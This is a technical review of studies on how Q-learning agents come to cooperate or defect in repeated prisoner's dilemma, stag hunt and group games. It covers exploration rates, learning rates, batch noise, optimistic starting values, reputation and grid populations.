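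Suppose both agents cooperate. Each occasionally defects at random and gets a high reward, so its estimate for defecting rises, but slowly, because it rarely defects. Eventually one agent's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it starts to defect. The other agent now gets little reward for cooperating and soon defects too. Both then update their estimates for defecting in almost every round, and these estimates fall quickly because mutual defection gives low rewards. They rarely cooperate, so their estimates for cooperating stay close to the reward they used to get from mutual cooperation. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, so both agents return to it and the cycle repeats.

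The cycle depends on the agents updating one of their two estimates more often than the other, and more exploration reduces this difference. Banchio and Mantegazza derived a formula for the share of time the agents prefer to cooperate. With g = 1.5, where the benefit is three times the cost, the share is 97% at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.4. It is 50% at the limit of ε = 0.42 and drops to zero just above it. The discount factor doesn't affect this limit.

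These results are for two agents that start with identical estimates and learn in such small steps that chance averages out. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) proved that if the learning rate stays fixed and exploration becomes ever rarer, agents without memory defect almost all the time in the long run. A single random defection can end mutual cooperation, but it takes at least two simultaneous random moves to leave the most stable state of mutual defection. The two results differ because Banchio and Mantegazza's simplification removes the chance events that eventually end cooperation in Xu and Zhao's model.

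Agents can take a very long time to reach the competitive outcome. In Xu and Zhao's simulations of price competition, the time needed grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor γ. One reason is that exploration can make a bad action look better. Suppose γ is 0.9, an agent's best Q-value is 10, and it tries an action with an estimate of 5 that earns nothing. The update moves the estimate towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the estimate rises even though the action failed. Which actions agents explore can therefore matter as much as how often they explore. When Xu and Zhao prevented at least one agent from exploring unprofitable actions, the agents reached the competitive outcome in a manageable time.

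Both pairs of economists also found that a different update rule removes this kind of cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that agents that update all their estimates at the same speed do not get caught in the cycle. In Xu and Zhao's model, cooperation cannot last, even without exploration, if agents update their estimates for every action in every round, which requires knowing what the actions they didn't take would have earned. Under win-stay, lose-shift, by contrast, cooperating actually earns more when the equilibrium conditions hold, so better estimates support cooperation.

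### Exploring bad-looking actions less often

An ε-greedy agent tries its worse-looking action equally often whether that action looks slightly worse or much worse. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, takes the size of the difference into account. The chance of picking an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's Q-value and τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1, an agent with two actions picks the one whose Q-value is lower about 27% of the time if the gap is 1, and about 0.7% of the time if the gap is 5. How much an agent explores at a given τ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling all payoffs doubles the gaps between Q-values, so the agent explores less.

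Exploring too little can prevent an agent from correcting a wrong estimate. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two softmax learners without memory, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The temperature τ is 1, the learning rate α is 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.8. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70%, and soon cooperated almost all the time. This lasted for about two million steps before cooperation collapsed, and the agents eventually fell into permanent oscillations.

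Such a phase can last so long because the agents rarely try defecting and learn little from each try. Steady cooperation moves the estimate for cooperating towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the estimate for defecting is still near 1, the gap is 14, and an agent tries defecting about once in 1.2 million steps. Defecting is really worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but each try moves the estimate only 1% of the way there. With γ = 0.97, the estimate for cooperating can approach 100. Goll and colleagues found that cooperation then outlasts any simulation they could feasibly run, even though their equations show that cooperation is not an equilibrium.

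Another player can exploit this kind of cooperation. Suppose a player that always defects replaces one of the two agents. The remaining agent's estimate of the value of cooperating shrinks by 0.2% a round, so it takes about 1,350 rounds to fall from 15 to 1. The defector collects 5 in nearly all of those rounds. A win-stay, lose-shift player defects in the round after the first defection, but it too cooperates with a constant defector every second round until it learns a new strategy.

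Softmax exploration can also favour cooperation in the long run. If defecting looks much worse than cooperating, softmax agents rarely make the single defection that would end cooperation. Waltman and Kaymak's proof of cooperation without memory relied on softmax exploration. Xu and Zhao's opposite result assumed that the chance of exploring an action doesn't shrink with its estimated value, and they acknowledge that softmax exploration favours collusive outcomes. Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, extended Waltman and Kaymak's analysis from a learning rate of 1 to lower rates and found that learning ends in either cooperation or defection, depending on the learning rate and the payoffs.

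These proofs describe what happens as exploration approaches zero, but Goll and colleagues held the temperature at 1, so their run does not contradict the proofs. Their payoffs (R − P = 2 and P − S = 1) also fall exactly on the borderline of Waltman and Kaymak's condition for cooperation.

Changing the temperature can have abrupt effects in games with more than one equilibrium. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) connects exploration to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how small parameter changes can make a system jump to a different state. For example, in a simple coordination game, two agents each choose A or B and get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. At τ = 0.30, agents that have settled on B choose A about 6% of the time. At τ = 0.33, that equilibrium no longer exists, and the agents move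 to one in which they choose A more than 99% of the time. If the designer then lowers τ again, they stay with A, so a short period of extra exploration can permanently move a pair from a worse equilibrium to a better one.

This example assumes that agents update both estimates at the same speed. Goll and colleagues point out that much of the theory of softmax learners, including Leonardos and Piliouras's paper, relies on this assumption, often implicitly. For the prisoner's dilemma, the standard equations predict that agents settle down within a few hundred steps, but the real learners cooperated for two million. In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, those equations also have only one equilibrium at any temperature, so the agents have no better equilibrium to jump to. The jumps are therefore more relevant to agents that update from large batches of experience, in games with several equilibria.

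### Should exploration fade over time?

With a constant exploration rate, a pair of agents never settles permanently on any strategy, because chance eventually moves it to another. The useful measure is therefore the share of time the pair spends cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied this measure for memory-one agents in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* and found that the agents can spend most of their time using cooperative strategies.

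They predict when this happens by comparing always defect with win-stay, lose-shift. Under each strategy, the better action has a higher Q-value than the worse one. The smaller this gap, the more easily a few unusual rounds can reverse the order and make the agent switch. A simple version of the comparison uses the smallest gap under each strategy. For T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and γ = 0.99, the gaps at ε = 0.01 are about 0.47 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.20 for always defect. At ε = 0.1 they are 0.29 and 0.22. They are equal at about ε = 0.135, so by this estimate cooperation stops dominating there, at about half the exploration rate that eliminates the cooperative equilibrium for Q-learners.

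Meylahn and Schäfer tested their own version of the boundary in simulations. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy for which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.85 to 0.95. They applied it only to settings where the agents' behaviour had settled into a steady long-run pattern within the simulated time. With very low exploration or learning rates, a pair of agents can take far longer than that to settle, and its starting point still matters.

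Many studies, including those by Calvano and colleagues and Kasberger and colleagues, instead let exploration fade to zero. This eliminates the payoff lost to slips, so two win-stay, lose-shift players end up cooperating in every round. The agents can also settle on a strategy, which makes the result easier to describe.

But a fading schedule gives the agents only a limited time to learn cooperation. Most such schedules start with nearly random play, and Bertrand and colleagues note that always defect is the only equilibrium when play is fully random. The agents therefore begin by learning to defect. They have to discover win-stay, lose-shift after ε falls below the cap but before exploration becomes too rare.

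If ε halves every 10,000 rounds and both agents still prefer to defect, they will accidentally cooperate in the same round about 200 times on average while ε falls from 0.33 to 0.01, which takes about 50,000 rounds. After that, the average is only 0.2 times over all remaining rounds, so agents that haven't learned to cooperate by then almost certainly never will.

Fading exploration can also preserve mistakes. Xu and Zhao proved that once agents without memory stop exploring, they can forever repeat any outcome in which both take the same action, including mutual cooperation. The cooperation that Kasberger and colleagues observed at R = 32 suggests that memory doesn't remove the problem. Meylahn and Schäfer object that agents that have stopped exploring cannot adapt well when their environment or the other agents change. They therefore expect pricing algorithms in real markets to keep exploring,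 so we may learn little about such algorithms from cooperation that appears only after exploration has faded.

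## How fast should the agents learn, and from what starting point?

Always defecting is an equilibrium at every setting that supports win-stay, lose-shift, so two patient agents can end up defecting even when they could sustain cooperation. Where they settle depends on their initial Q-values, the size of their updates and chance. Barfuss and Meylahn separated these influences by studying three versions of the learning process in the same two games, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 and one with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

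| Learning process | Share that reaches win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Full information, α = 1 | At most 1/64 of strategy pairs |
| Full information, α and ε below about 0.1 | Up to 40–50% of starting values |
| Batches of real experience, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 | More than 80% of runs |

### Why large steps miss cooperation

In the simplest version, each agent knows the other's current strategy exactly and α is 1, so each switches at once to the best reply. Barfuss and Meylahn traced these switches from all 256 pairs of memory-one strategies. At most four pairs led to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, γ and ε. The agents rarely reach it because each replies to a strategy that the other is about to drop. For example, two patient tit-for-tat players both switch to always cooperating, and then both to always defecting.

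The second version keeps the full information but makes α smaller than 1. Each update uses the average result that the other agent's current strategy would produce, so only the starting values are random. Barfuss and Meylahn ran this process from 250 random starting points at γ = 0.99. When α and ε were both below about 0.1, up to 40 to 50% of the starting points led to the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. When either was larger, more than half led to the always-defect strategy.

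These agents have the same information as before but use less of it in each update. This helps, probably because small steps change an agent's preferred actions one situation at a time, so the other agent can respond to each change before the next.

*Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with ordinary Q-learners whose Q-values started near zero. A low α and a high γ led both agents to behave like win-stay, lose-shift players. With other settings, the agents began to tolerate each other's defections, cooperation became unstable, and the always-defect strategy took over. The effect of exploration was less consistent.

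### How chance helps

Real learners estimate the average result of an action from a limited number of rounds, so their updates contain sampling noise. Barfuss and Meylahn controlled this noise with the batch size K, the number of rounds whose results an agent averages before it updates its Q-values. Ordinary Q-learning updates after every round, so it has K = 1, and the noise-free process corresponds to an infinite K.

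The 1,000 pairs of agents started from random values, with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3, and with K = 4,096 in the first game and K = 2,048 in the second. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose to more than 80%. Without noise, more than half of the starting points had led to always defect at the same α.

In simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept rising, while the shares of grim trigger and always defect rose at first and then fell. They suggest that lucky and unlucky runs of rewards push agents out of the other strategies more often than out of win-stay, lose-shift, but they leave a formal treatment of this hypothesis to future work.

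Grim trigger can decline without noise because it is not an equilibrium in either game at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. At that ε, the upper limit on γ for grim trigger to be an equilibrium is about 0.90 in the first game and about 0.93 in the second. But always defect is an equilibrium, so only chance can move a pair of agents away from it.

A rough calculation for the first game shows how this can happen. It assumes that each Q-value moves towards the average of its own results in the batch, or stays the same if it has none. In a batch of 4,096 rounds, an always-defect player tries cooperating after mutual defection about 185 times. The other player also cooperates in about nine of these rounds, give or take three. It would have to cooperate in about 42 of them to make cooperating look as good as defecting, so chance has almost no effect on this choice.

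After mutual cooperation, chance has a much larger effect. Two always-defect players reach that situation only about ten times per batch, and each tries cooperating there about once every two batches. If both cooperate again, the batch average for cooperating usually consists of that one result. At α = 0.3, this raises the estimate for cooperating from 0.215 below the estimate for defecting to about 0.13 above it. At α = 0.1, it would still be about 0.10 below.

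This coincidence occurs about once in 160,000 rounds and switches both players at once from always defect to grim trigger. Very patient grim-trigger players then tend to learn to cooperate after mutual defection too, which makes them win-stay, lose-shift players. The first switch may not last, because in later batches the agents also learn how much they can gain by defecting on a cooperator.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players are much less exposed to such accidents, because the action they test least is worse than the alternative by a wide margin. That action is cooperating after a round in which only one of them cooperated. Its value is about 1.0 below that of defecting, and each player still tries it about ten times per batch in each of the two situations. After mutual cooperation, the value of defecting is only about 0.32 below that of cooperating, but each player tests defecting there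 about 170 times per batch, which gives it plenty of data to compare the two.

When two agents are both learning, noise can leave both better off because it lets them escape a bad equilibrium that accurate learning would keep them in. For a single agent in a fixed environment, by contrast, better information can only improve learning.

### Batch size and learning rate together

Geng and colleagues showed mathematically that the typical random error in an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the error. The error in a single Q-value depends on how many times the agent tried that action in that situation during the batch, so some Q-values can be very noisy even after a batch of thousands of rounds.

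To find out which equilibrium the noise favours, Geng and colleagues studied the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the best reply to a defector. The agents learned in self-play and had no memory. With rare exploration and batches large enough to contain many exploratory moves, the rates at which they switch are roughly

Leaving cooperation: exp[ −(K/α) × ((R − T)/(T − P))² ]

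Leaving defection: exp[ −(K/α) × ((P − S)/(R − S))² ]

In the formulas, only the ratio of batch size to learning rate, K/α, matters, so doubling the learning rate has the same effect as halving the batch. With R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the squared fractions are 4 and 1/16. Leaving cooperation is therefore far less likely than leaving defection, and the agents spend most of their time cooperating. Both rates fall exponentially as K grows, so agents with large batches can stay stuck in defection for a very long time. In simulations with these payoffs, agents that started from defection reached cooperation sooner with smaller batches.

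Geng and colleagues state that noise favours cooperation if R + S > T + P, meaning that cooperating gives a higher average payoff than defecting against a partner that is equally likely to do either. Their formulas imply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, it fails when R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, but the agents still leave defection more easily than cooperation because the squared fractions are 1 and 1/4.

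The condition can never hold in a prisoner's dilemma, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. It therefore cannot explain why memory-one agents learn win-stay, lose-shift. For those agents, the relevant comparison is between each strategy's gaps in Q-values and the noise in those values, as in the calculation above.

Geng and colleagues also simulated a repeated donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, which is Barfuss and Meylahn's second game after rescaling. The agents used batches of 64 rounds, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.999 and exploration that fell from 1 to 0.01. They started with the always-defect strategy and moved to win-stay, lose-shift. This supports the claim that agents can escape from defection, but the change in exploration makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from batch noise.

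### How long does it take?

Barfuss and Meylahn's agents took on the order of a million rounds to reach high cooperation when they updated after every round, and on the order of 100,000 when they updated in batches. The speedup is surprising because in 100,000 rounds an agent makes only about 24 updates with a batch size of K = 4,096, and about 49 with K = 2,048.

However, the two sets of runs also differed in exploration rate and learning rate. The agents that updated every round had ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, while those that used batches had ε = 0.1 and α = 0.3. Two defectors accidentally cooperate in the same round 100 times as often at the higher exploration rate. Batching may have contributed to the tenfold gain, but these runs don't show how much. A fair test would vary only K.

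Even the faster learning is slow for agents that act in the real world. At one round every half hour, 100,000 rounds take almost six years and a million take 57. Agents that meet so rarely would have to learn in simulation first, or start from values that already favour cooperation.

Barfuss and Meylahn tested how much their result depended on the settings by varying K from 1,000 to 10,000 and trying five values each of α and ε. For each combination, they ran 1,000 pairs at γ = 0.99 and recorded the share playing win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds, as well as how long this share took to reach 40%. The final share was close to 100% for many combinations.

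Exploration had the clearest effect. At ε = 0.3, there was little cooperation, even though win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium in both games at γ = 0.99. At ε = 0.03, the agents learned more slowly than at intermediate rates. A higher α sped up learning but sometimes reduced the final level of cooperation. Batch size had no consistent effect across the grid. When α and ε were each 0.1 or 0.2, the agents quickly reached high cooperation with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds.

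The effect of K may be unclear partly because every run had the same number of rounds. Agents with K = 1,000 made 2,000 updates, while those with K = 10,000 made 200. Larger batches therefore reduced both the noise and the number of updates agents could learn from.

The preprint lists the values of both α and ε as 0.003, 0.006, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. But its discussion refers to results at ε = 0.03, so the two lowest values are probably misprints for 0.03 and 0.06. The difference matters to anyone copying the settings, because 200 updates move a Q-value about 45% of the way to a fixed target at α = 0.003 and almost all the way at α = 0.03.

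### A path from defection to cooperation

Agents that start with suitable Q-values can stop defecting without relying on luck. Bertrand and colleagues proved this for two players that share one Q-table and begin by always defecting. They used the shared-pool game from Banchio and Mantegazza. Each player gets 2g if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 2 + g for defecting on a cooperator and g for cooperating with a defector. With g = 1.8, these payoffs are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6, well above the minimum of 0.125 that win-stay, lose-shift requires in this game.

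The agents pass through a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call it lose-shift, and Kasberger and colleagues call it win-shift, lose-shift.

The path depends on four entries in the shared table, which must satisfy the conditions below. Defecting must also start with the higher Q-value in every situation.

| Q-value | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after mutual defection | Between 5 and 6.5 | 6 |
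| Defect after mutual defection | Below the value for cooperating after mutual cooperation | 7 |
| Cooperate after mutual cooperation | Between 6.5 and 9 | 8 |
| Defect after mutual cooperation | No separate condition | 8.5 |

In the example, suppose α is 0.1 and the agents never explore. At first, they defect in every round. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 7 towards 5, because a reward of 2 in every round is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. After 17 rounds, this value drops below 6, the value of cooperating in the same situation. Both agents then cooperate after mutual defection, which makes them lose-shift players.

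They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8.5 towards 6.5, which is the true value of defecting now and alternating from then on. After four more rounds, this value drops below 8, and the agents start to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which means they have reached win-stay, lose-shift. The value of cooperating then rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9, so they have no reason to change again.

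In this example, if the value of cooperating after mutual defection started below 5, the value of defecting would never fall below it, and the agents would defect forever. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5, they would keep alternating. The upper bound of 9 keeps this value from falling once steady cooperation begins.

Bertrand and colleagues call such starting values optimistic. On the scale where R = 1 and P = 0, the bounds take a simpler form:

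0 < Q(cooperate after DD) < γ/(1 − γ²) < Q(cooperate after CC) < 1/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.6, the last two bounds are about 0.94 and 2.5, and at γ = 0.99 they are about 50 and 100. A designer using this method with patient agents must therefore set the initial value of cooperating after mutual cooperation to at least half of its highest possible true value.

Bertrand and colleagues also tested neural networks, whose values are hard to set directly. For learners like these, the researchers suggest training first with completely random play. A random partner cooperates half the time, so the agents learn higher values than two defectors would. In the game with g = 1.8, the learned values in every situation are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating.

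These values violate two of the conditions. The value of cooperating after mutual defection is above 6.5, and the value of defecting after mutual defection is higher than the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation. Yet if exploration then stops and α is 0.1, the agents still reach win-stay, lose-shift in nine rounds under the same update rule. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Training schedules that begin with random play may create useful optimism in the same way, but if exploration decreases slowly, the high values have time to fall before the agents can benefit from them.

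### How far the proof reaches

When α is small, the number of rounds in each stage is proportional to 1/α. In the example, the first stage takes 17 rounds at α = 0.1 and 173 at α = 0.01. Each stage also takes longer when γ is higher.

Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that explore, but the result is weaker. If α and ε are small enough, then with high probability the agents reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift in a time of order 1/α. Lose-shift produces mutual cooperation only half the time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee steady cooperation. It also doesn't establish how long the agents will keep the strategy they reach.

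The proof's estimate of the probability is also very cautious. In the first stage of the example, if each player takes its worse-looking action 1% of the time, the chance that neither explores during the 17 rounds is about 71%. The proof's general bound on this chance is useful only if the exploration rate is below about four in a million. The evidence for ordinary exploration rates therefore comes from simulations.

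In those simulations, Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of α and ε 100 times for 2,000 rounds, with optimistic starting values. Smaller values of both settings made cooperation more likely. When α is smaller, a stray defection changes the starting values less. In this game, one update can change a Q-value by at most 5α, which is 0.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.05 at α = 0.01. The two ranges that the proof requires are 1.5 and 2.5 wide, so a few large updates can push a value out of its range.

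Different starting points explain why the grid seems to conflict with Barfuss and Meylahn's finding that a higher α speeds up learning. Optimistic agents need only a short, predictable sequence of updates, which even slow learners can complete in 2,000 rounds. Agents that start in settled mutual defection have to wait for rare accidents, and a higher α lets them learn more from each one.

The main limitation is the shared table, which makes both players change their preferred action in the same round. With separate tables, one player may start cooperating after mutual defection while the other still defects. The first player gets 1.8 and tends to lower its estimate for cooperating, while the other gets 3.8 and tends to raise its estimate for defecting. Both changes make the next step on the path less likely.

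Without exploration, two separate tables with identical starting values would behave exactly like one shared table. Assuming a shared table therefore matters when the starting values differ or exploration makes the players' experiences diverge. Bertrand and colleagues point to Barfuss and Meylahn's runs with separate tables as evidence that cooperation can still be common. But those agents switched between strategies over time, which the self-play proof does not cover.

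### When slow learning leads to defection

The advantage of a small α doesn't carry over to agents without memory. Dolgopolov worked out where such agents end up in the long run as exploration becomes ever rarer. These agents keep one estimate of the immediate payoff for each action, so the discount factor has no effect.

With ε-greedy exploration, the agents always end up defecting, whatever the learning rate, for the same reason as in Xu and Zhao's model. With softmax exploration, two agents that learn and explore at the same rates end up cooperating if

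2 × [ (P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + … + (P − q_z) ] < R − P

The first term uses q₁ = S, the lowest value the estimate for cooperating can reach. Each later q is the estimate after one more round of mutual cooperation, so q_l = R − (1 − α)^(l−1) × (R − S). It takes z such rounds to raise the estimate to at least P. The left-hand side measures how unlikely this sequence is under softmax exploration, and the right-hand side measures how unlikely a single defection is when both agents cooperate.

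For T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the right-hand side is 1. At α = 1, one round of mutual cooperation is enough and the left-hand side is 0.4, which gives the same condition as Waltman and Kaymak's. At α = 0.1, the agents need two rounds and the left-hand side is 0.56, so they still end up cooperating. At α = 0.01, they need 19 rounds and the left-hand side is about 3.7, so they end up defecting. The switch from cooperation to defection occurs as α falls below about 0.04.

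Agents without memory depend on coincidences to reach cooperation, and a small learning rate α reduces the effect of each one. Memory-one agents have the same trouble leaving always defect, but with good starting values they can reach win-stay, lose-shift without any coincidence. That strategy remains stable under small updates. Dolgopolov's result also applies when the agents' learning rates differ. If either agent learns slowly enough, both end up defecting, however fast the other learns.

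## Do the same settings work in larger groups and changing environments?

When the same two agents meet in every round, each can respond to the other's last move. In a large population, an agent that defects may never meet the same partner again. Cooperation then needs another link between what an agent does now and what it receives later. Geng and colleagues worked out how patient agents must be to cooperate when that link is a reputation, a shared environment or the state of a group project.

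### Conditions beyond pairs

Suppose agents meet random partners in a donation game with cost c and benefit b. An agent has a good reputation if it cooperated in its last game and a bad one if it defected. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Everyone cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. An agent that defects on a good partner saves c now, but its next partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and then withholds b. Cooperating is therefore better if

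γq > c/b

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, the agents' patience, γ, must exceed 0.22. With the same b and c, no value of γ is high enough if agents see reputations less than 20% of the time.

This result depends on Geng and colleagues' requirement that agents defect against bad partners. An agent free to choose would cooperate with bad partners too, since giving up c would protect its own reputation and the comparison would be the same as before. But if everyone cooperated with bad partners, an agent would lose nothing by having a bad reputation. More elaborate rules avoid this problem by letting a good agent defect against a bad one without losing its good reputation. Eight such rules, the "leading eight", support cooperation if γ > c/b and agents almost always see reputations.

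In the second case, agents observe only the state of their environment. Cooperating gives the partner b_A when the environment is productive and a smaller benefit, b_B, when it is degraded. Any defection leaves the environment degraded in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. If both agents normally cooperate in either state, a defector saves c now and loses b_A − b_B in the next round, so cooperating is better if

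γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, γ must exceed 1/3. Exploration at ε = 0.1 raises this minimum only to 0.37. Another strategy is to cooperate only while the environment is productive, which requires a γ of just 0.2. But it has the same weakness as grim trigger, because after one slip the environment stays degraded until both agents cooperate by accident.

The third case is a group of k agents. Each member can pay c into a pool, which grows by a factor r before the whole group shares it equally. The factor is r_A in a productive environment and r_B in a degraded one. The chance that a productive environment degrades equals the share of members who defect, and only cooperation by the whole group restores it. Cooperation by everyone in both states is stable if

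k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), provided that γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1

A single defector in a productive environment saves c but loses its share of the return on that contribution, r_A × c/k. It also creates a 1/k chance of degradation, which would reduce its payoff by c(r_A − r_B) in the next round. The share and the chance of degradation both shrink as the group grows, so the condition limits group size. The side condition ensures that members also have an incentive to restore a degraded environment, where one defection is certain to prevent recovery. Under this condition, the resulting loss of γ(r_A − r_B)c is at least as large as the c saved by defecting.

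With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is about 4.4, so groups of up to four can sustain cooperation. The side condition is stricter than necessary for some groups. The exact conditions in the paper's supplement give a minimum γ of 0.375 for a group of three and 0.75 for a group of four. A group of five cannot sustain this kind of cooperation at any γ.

Geng and colleagues also simulated all three cases, running each 100 times with the same settings as in their repeated donation game. The agents again started out defecting, and they learned to cooperate in the reputation and environment games. In the group game, played by 105 agents on a network, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger ones. All of these runs used γ = 0.999, far above most of the thresholds, so they show that learners can reach these equilibria but not how much patience learners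 need in practice. In pairs, learners often needed far more patience than the thresholds require.

### Reputation on a grid

Three studies placed large numbers of Q-learners on grids, where each agent plays only with its neighbours: *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026).

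| | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 |
| **Neighbours per agent** | 4 | 4 | 1 to 12 |
| **T, R, P, S** | 1 + b, 1, 0, −b | 1.6, 1, 0, 0 | 1.1, 1, 0, −0.1 |
| **What an agent observes** | Number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours | Its own last action | Number of cooperating neighbours |
| **Main settings (α, γ, ε)** | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.02 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.01 |
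| **Range of α and γ tested** | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Several values of each |

In the model by Zhao and colleagues, each agent has a reputation between 0 and 1 that rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. All the agents ended up cooperating when b, the extra payoff from defecting, was at most 0.42. At higher values, cooperation collapsed abruptly. Near the threshold, at b = 0.45 and 0.47, runs with the same settings ended with either high cooperation or almost all agents defecting, depending on whether clusters of cooperators survived the early rounds.

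When the researchers varied α and γ at b = 0.42, cooperation emerged only with a small α and a large γ. This value of b is at the edge of the range where full cooperation was possible, so easier games may allow a wider range of settings.

However, reputation in this model also changes what the agents are trying to maximise. The higher the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, the more its reward depends on their payoffs instead of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculate that once this average exceeds 4b/(1 + 5b), about 0.54 at b = 0.42, cooperating brings a higher immediate reward than defecting, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. The result is therefore weak evidence that self-interested agents would cooperate, though it may be useful to a designer who can choose the agents' rewards.

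### Exploration in a population

Li and colleagues tested a rule that makes agents explore more when their reputation is below their neighbours' average and less when it is above. At the strongest setting, with a baseline rate of 2% and reputations from 0 to 100, an agent 50 points below the average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above it about 0.3% of the time. Over 100,000 steps and 20 runs per setting, this rule raised cooperation, and the reverse rule lowered it. Agents with low reputations are mostly defectors, so random moves give them a chance to try cooperating, whereas random moves by agents with high reputations, who mostly cooperate, would often be damaging defections.

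Reputation counted for 60% of the reward in the main runs, which raises the same concern as before. But adaptive exploration still helped when the researchers removed reputation from the reward, so this finding does not depend on changing the agents' goals. The near-full cooperation when reputation counted for 90% is less informative because, by the researchers' calculation, cooperating then brings a higher immediate reward whatever the neighbours do.

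The researchers also varied the baseline exploration rate. Cooperation rose slightly at first, fell sharply at intermediate rates, and then climbed towards 50% as the rate approached 1, but only because agents were choosing randomly between two actions. As in the other studies, a smaller α and a larger γ generally favoured cooperation. These settings mattered much less when they combined adaptive exploration with a rule that gave low-reputation agents extra credit for cooperating and high-reputation agents an extra penalty for defecting.

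An earlier study, *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), found a similar trade-off in exploration when agents could choose their partners. The agents were Q-learners that used small neural networks instead of tables. Each agent saw every other agent's last action, chose a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The discount factor γ was 0.99, and the exploration rate was 0.05 during play and 0.1 when choosing partners.

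With random partners, the agents learned to defect. When they could choose their partners, they first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. But cooperators were in demand as partners, and some agents began to cooperate with other cooperators and retaliate against defectors. After about 15,000 training episodes, most interactions were cooperative and most agents played tit-for-tat. Two memory-one Q-learners cannot settle on tit-for-tat, but in a mixed population a partner's last move helps show whether that partner habitually defects.

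With more exploration, the population went through these phases faster but ended up with less cooperation. With too little exploration, the agents never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes. As in pairs, random moves help cooperation start but disrupt it once it is established.

### When a larger learning rate helps

Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 and ran each simulation for 2 million rounds. Cooperation peaked at about three neighbours. Even then, agents cooperated for only about 6 rounds at a time on average and defected for about 15. With 12 neighbours, agents usually cooperated for only one round at a time, and they changed their action in 14% of rounds, far more often than random exploration alone would cause.

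As expected, agents almost never cooperated when the discount factor γ was 0.7 or less, however many neighbours they had. The learning rate α did not have the expected effect, since a larger α reduced cooperation among agents with few neighbours but increased it among agents with many.

Ku and colleagues attribute this to how much experience an agent gets in each situation. An agent with three neighbours can see 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them cooperate, so it has four situations to learn about. An agent with 12 neighbours has 13, and it rarely encounters the ones with many cooperators.

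The table gives a rough calculation of how large the difference can be. It assumes that each neighbour cooperates independently in 20% of rounds, and shows how much an agent learns in 2 million rounds, at ε = 0.01, about the situation in which two-thirds of its neighbours cooperate. The last two columns show how far the agent's estimate for the worse-looking action moves towards a fixed target, as a share of the initial distance.

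| Situation | Visits | Trials of the worse-looking action | Progress at α = 0.1 | Progress at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 neighbours cooperate | 192,000 | 960 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 8 of 12 neighbours cooperate | About 1,000 | About 5 | 41% | 97% |

With three neighbours, even slow learning has time to finish, so a larger learning rate (α) mainly makes the estimates noisier. With 12 neighbours, a larger α also adds noise, but the estimates reflect experience, whereas an agent that learns slowly may still be acting on its random starting values after 2 million rounds.

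In the runs by Zhao and colleagues that ended in defection, situations with three or more cooperators became so rare that the agents' Q-values for them stayed close to their random starting values. This is direct evidence of unfinished learning, because the agents had learned to defect among defectors but not what to do among cooperators.

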